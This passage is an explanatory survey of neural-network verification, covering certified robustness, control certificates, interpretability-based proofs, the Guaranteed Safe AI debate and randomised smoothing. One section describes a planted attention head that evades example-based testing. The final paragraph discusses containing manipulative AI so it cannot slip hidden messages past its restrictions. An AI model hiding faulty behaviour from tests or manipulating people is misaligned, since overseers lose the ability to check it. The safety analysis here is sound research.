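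Old counterexamples are also useful, because running the edited network on one shows immediately whether the network still breaks the property there. If it doesn't, there may be another counterexample nearby, so the SMT method searches the case that contained the old one before it returns to the cases it had proved. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer tool, Olive, which clearly outperforms IVAN on queries that have counterexamples and matches it on properties that hold.

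Some ways to speed up verification work only while the network's weights stay fixed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that a solver has already ruled out, across different queries about one network. After an edit, a combination that used to be impossible may become possible, so the solver can't simply reuse the old conflicts.

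A different approach is to bound how much the edit changed the output. ReluDiff, which Ugare and colleagues describe as complementary to IVAN, does this by analysing the old and new networks together over the same set of inputs. If the old proof guaranteed a margin of at least 0.3 and the edit can change the margin by at most 0.1 anywhere in the set, the new margin is at least 0.2 and the property still holds. If the old proof guaranteed only 0.05, the same bound on the change doesn't show whether the property still holds, and the verifier has to examine the new network directly.

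## What a proved property leaves open

If a verifier is sound, its proof is correct, and the deployed network computes exactly the function the verifier analysed, then the user knows that every input in P leads to an output in Q. How much this reveals about the network's behaviour depends on how large P is and whether Q expresses what the user wanted.

### Inputs near the test images

At ε = 2/255, each of the 6,604 boxes counted in CNN-7's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 spans at most 4/255 of each pixel's range, so together they fill less than 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ of the space of possible inputs. This fraction exaggerates how little they cover, because most of that space is noise that no camera would record. But a second photograph of the same object, taken a moment later, will usually differ from the first by more than 2/255 in some pixel and so fall outside the box.

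A user can run the verifier on each new photograph as it arrives. Without a known label, though, the verifier can only prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout the box. If the network classifies a truck as a ship, the proof may show that the network also classifies every other picture in the box as a ship.

Wrong labels in the test set cause a similar problem. Tao and Thakur, like most researchers, define local robustness relative to the label stored in the dataset. If someone labelled a truck as a ship, a certificate for that image guarantees the wrong answer, and an editor given the same label would enforce that answer. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Up to 100 of the 6,604 certificates could be for wrong answers, or the network could be provably right on up to 100 images that count as failures. The share of images on which it provably gives the true answer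 could therefore be anywhere from 65.04% to 67.04%.

A label that is correct for the original input may not be correct for the whole region. With a large enough ε, the box around a handwritten 1 contains images that most people would read as a 7. Similarly, a ball around the word "good" may contain "bad".

### Whole regions of a small state space

The ACAS Xu properties cover ranges of inputs chosen without reference to test examples. The networks' five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The property about a distant and much slower aircraft covers every combination of inputs that fits this description, including encounters that nobody has recorded or simulated. Such a property can be proved because the range of five inputs can be split into small enough pieces, and because an engineer can write "distant and much slower" as inequalities. Nobody has been able to do the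 same for the pixel values of all pictures of dogs.

The property limits only one score in one kind of encounter. Proving that the aircraft never collide would also require a model of how they move after each piece of advice.

Control certificates include this information. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target is x, which has to stay between −1 and 1. In each time step the deviation changes to 1.2x + u, where u is the output of a controller. If the controller computes u = −0.5x, the next deviation is 0.7x. Every state in the safe range therefore leads to another state in the safe range, so a machine that starts there never leaves it. With a neural network N as the controller, the verifier has to prove that

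−1 ≤ 1.2x + N(x) ≤ 1 for all x from −1 to 1.

This is an ordinary property about a single step, but repeating the argument extends the guarantee to every later step. For more complicated systems, engineers look for a function, often called a barrier certificate, that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones.

The guarantee depends on a factor of 1.2. If the true factor is 1.6, because the machine is carrying a heavier load, the next deviation is 1.1x. A machine that starts at 0.5 then leaves the safe range after eight steps, even though the proof contains no mistake. Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by proving the property for every factor from 1.0 to 1.4, though that proof still doesn't cover 1.6. For factors in that range, the controller above keeps the next deviation to at most 0.9 times the current one.

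### Accuracy over every possible input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers over their entire input space. They trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each transformer has a single attention head and no other layers between the embeddings and the output scores.

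The simplest proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, but the computation grows exponentially with sequence length. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copies the number it attends to most.

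Their second proof uses the fact that attention averages contributions from the four positions. To prove that the network is right on (5, 9, 30, 12), it is enough to check sequences with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value, such as (5, 5, 30, 12) and (9, 9, 30, 12). There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of these three numbers. This is called the cubic proof because its computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

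Still shorter proofs, called sub-cubic, avoid going through all these combinations by finding the worst case for different parts of the network separately. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

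The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times less computation than the cubic one but loses 25 points, for the same reason that interval arithmetic is loose on x − x. Suppose the margin is the sum of y and z/10 − y, where y and z lie between 0 and 1. Minimizing each term separately gives 0 and −1, so the bound is −1, although the true minimum is 0. The averaging trick moves 0.05 − y, the part of the second term that doesn't depend on z, into the first term. The two minima are then 0.05 and −0.05, so the bound is exact.

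The trick works only where the researchers understand which parts vary together. The table of attention scores, for example, is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, but the table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. This happened in a network with one layer, and they expect the problem to persist in larger networks. They suggest researchers may have to settle for estimates of the typical case.

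Even the exact figure of 99.92% allows an average of about 13,000 wrong answers per network, and an average over all inputs doesn't show which inputs produce them. The copying mechanism is reliable only for numbers above about 7. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so a network could fail on all of them and still have an accuracy above 99.98%. The guarantee would therefore be of little use to someone who mostly enters small numbers.

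*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the same approach, which it describes mainly as a way to grade explanations of a network. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound, a shorter proof, or both. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single simple pattern.

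### One skill on a fixed list of prompts

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) applied formal proofs to a transformer the size of GPT-2, but for a much narrower claim. The task is to close a quotation with the kind of mark, single or double, that opened it.

Somani first made the network easier to verify by replacing softmax with sparsemax and GELU with a piecewise-linear activation. Additional training then allowed layer normalisation to be removed with almost no loss in quality. Next, Somani replaced the scoring step of an attention head with a short program that selects positions using fixed rules, and adjusted only that head's weights. The proof concerns a circuit, which is a selected part of the network with everything else switched off. Its three connections run from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, from that layer to the modified head, and from the head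 to the output scores.

On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved four properties of this circuit:

- It chooses the same mark as a simple reference program.
- Changing irrelevant text in the prompt doesn't change its choice.
- Removing any one of the three connections changes its choice on some prompts, in fact on 640 of them.
- Its choice stays the same if every entry of the vector just before the output scores moves by up to 0.01.

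Running the circuit on the list would be enough to check the first property, as Somani acknowledges. The last property needs a proof because it covers infinitely many vectors. The proof is short because the scores are linear in this vector, which makes a linear bound on the margin exact. The smallest radius Somani certified was about 0.015. The perturbation applies to a vector inside the network, so this doesn't guarantee that the choice stays the same if the prompt is reworded.

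The proofs don't cover any prompt outside the list, and Somani reports a short synthetic input on which the circuit fails. They also compare only the two quotation marks, so the full model could still score some other word higher. The circuit isn't the model's only way of doing the task. When Somani switched off the two most relevant heads, before replacing any, the model still got the mark right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

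Somani built the circuit this way because searches for one in the unmodified attention heads kept failing. For a similar task with brackets, the first search found a circuit that was correct on all 256 prompts used in the search but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second search used 512 prompts, and its circuit still failed on one of another 256. The third circuit was correct on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

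### Why examples alone may not be enough

In Somani's searches, a circuit could pass every available test and still fail on the next batch. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many tests are needed to rule this out. They assume the tester knows the network's architecture but not its weights, and sees only its answers on chosen inputs. The tests certify the network if every set of weights that passes them all gives the right answer on every input.

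Suppose a network's inputs are strings of 100 bits, and we sort them into 2⁴⁰ groups (about a trillion) by the bits in 40 chosen positions. For each group, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis construct a network that answers correctly on every input outside the group but wrongly on at least one input in it. This network has one more attention head in the last layer than the original, and six more numbers in the vector at each position. The extra head checks whether the 40 bits match the group's pattern and overrides the answer if they do.

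Each test input belongs to a single group, so it can expose at most one of these faulty networks. Any set of fewer than 2⁴⁰ tests therefore leaves at least one faulty network undetected. In general, t chosen positions require at least 2ᵗ tests, and t can be as large as the input length. The result holds for every function the original architecture can compute, including some that a modest number of tests would certify if the extra head weren't available. The proof uses a simplified form of attention that averages the highest-scoring positions instead of applying softmax.

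Even if the tester permits some mistakes, it still needs exponentially many examples when the number permitted grows only polynomially with the input length. Permitting a fixed percentage of mistakes makes the task easier, but an error rate of 0.1% on 100-bit inputs still allows about 10²⁷ wrong answers.

The theorem does not apply to verifiers that read the weights, which can inspect the extra head directly, as Gross and colleagues did with the whole network. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such faulty networks. In a related experiment, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions. Some made no errors in extensive checks but then failed on a large new test set, often on different inputs from one another. So the problem can occur without anyone planting it, though the experiment doesn't establish how common it is.

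### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without analysing the network's layers. It turns a network N into a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs N on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and N gives label l with probability at least p, where p is above 0.5. The new classifier then returns l for every input within straight-line distance

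r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The reason is that moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the input moves by a distance d, the probability of l can fall from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), whatever N computes. This stays above 0.5 as long as d is less than r.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the certifier estimates it from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get label l, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the certified radius is about 0.62. Around a CIFAR-10 image, a ball of this radius contains the whole ℓ∞ box for ε = 2/255, whose corners are about 0.43 from the centre, but not the box for 8/255, whose corners are 1.74 away. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would increase only to about 0.95.

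The 99.9% confidence level refers to the random sampling, not to the probability that an attack will fail. If someone certifies 10,000 images this way, up to ten of the certificates may be false on average. When the true p is at least 0.9931, no input within the radius changes the ideal majority label.

The certificate also applies to the vote, not to N. In the networks with planted errors described earlier, the wrong answers lay in such thin regions that random noise would hardly ever hit them. Correct votes would outnumber the wrong ones, so the certificate could be valid while N fails inside the radius. A user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote, which means running N many times for each input and accepting a small risk that the sample picks the wrong winner. The advantage is that the method works for an N of any size or design, including one with attention layers.

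Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It leaves the network unchanged but returns a set of labels instead of one. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled examples that were not used in training. For each one, the developer computes a score that is high when the network gave the true label a low probability. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the method returns every label whose score is at or below it. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 90%.

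This guarantee holds even for a poor network, although the sets may be too large to be useful. But the 90% is an average over inputs. If one input in nine comes from a rare group, the method could include the true label 95% of the time for everyone else and only 50% of the time for that group. The guarantee also fails when new inputs come from a different source, such as an attacker who chooses them. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, robustness certificates cover the worst input in a region.

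### Can "harmless" be a property?

All the guarantees so far concern a network's outputs, but people who worry about AI systems mostly care about the effects of those outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to give guarantees about outcomes. They propose three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the control example, 1.2x + u is the world model, and staying between −1 and 1 is the specification.

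A specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. An engineer can't define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels but can require a car to stay a certain distance from every pedestrian. The hard part is then the world model, which has to describe how people move and how they appear to the car's cameras.

For a chatbot, even writing the specification is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that it never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The requirement could instead be that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

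Tao and Thakur acknowledge the same difficulty with chatbots but see some promise in simpler substitute properties and in learning specifications from data. A developer could prove that a chatbot never outputs any word on a list, but the same dangerous instructions can be written in other words. If the specification relies on a second network to classify outputs as harmful or harmless, the proof establishes only that this network classifies the output as harmless, so harmful outputs that it misclassifies still satisfy the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute which tracks harm well in normal use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

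In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) is sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but that proof didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a faulty transistor. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

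Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also considers networks with billions of parameters far too large for verification tools. The published results are consistent with this, since even the largest network in the 2026 competition was far smaller. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal methods to be one of several approaches to safety.

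Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that might really happen. Relaxations rely on the same idea, as does the range from 1.0 to 1.4 in the control example. To screen DNA for dangerous viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein it encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. This avoids simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check also tests for a narrower property than "harmless". Dickson had pointed out that a sequence could do harm if someone inserted it into a cell by other means, which Ammann's check would not rule out.

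Dickson also objects that supporters of the approach promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that they don't, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how doubts about the model affect such a limit. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The drop supports Dickson's view that guarantees about the real world will hold only for short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough if a simpler backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier then has to prove only that the system will remain in a state from which the backup can recover.

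Ammann also recommends monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. A commenter on the post objected that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but a proof that assumes a factor between 1.0 and 1.4 is more useful if someone is measuring the factor. It is harder to answer the commenter's other objection, that nobody can build models of complex situations that are both broad enough to be safe and narrow enough to prove anything.

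Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Part of the argument is a proof that even a simplified form of the task, in which a system checks the meaning of its own outputs, is NP-complete. That proof alone doesn't settle whether the limits are fundamental, since finding counterexamples for ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and verifiers still answer many such queries.

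The two sides agree most about chatbots. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for them, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. He recommends it for better understood problems, such as running power grids and supply chains. For very capable systems that might manipulate people, the plan is to keep them from communicating freely. The system would submit a solution to a well-defined problem, with proofs that the solution is correct and unique. Its only choice would then be whether to answer, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. Another commenter on the post asked what share of economically valuable work could be done under such restrictions.
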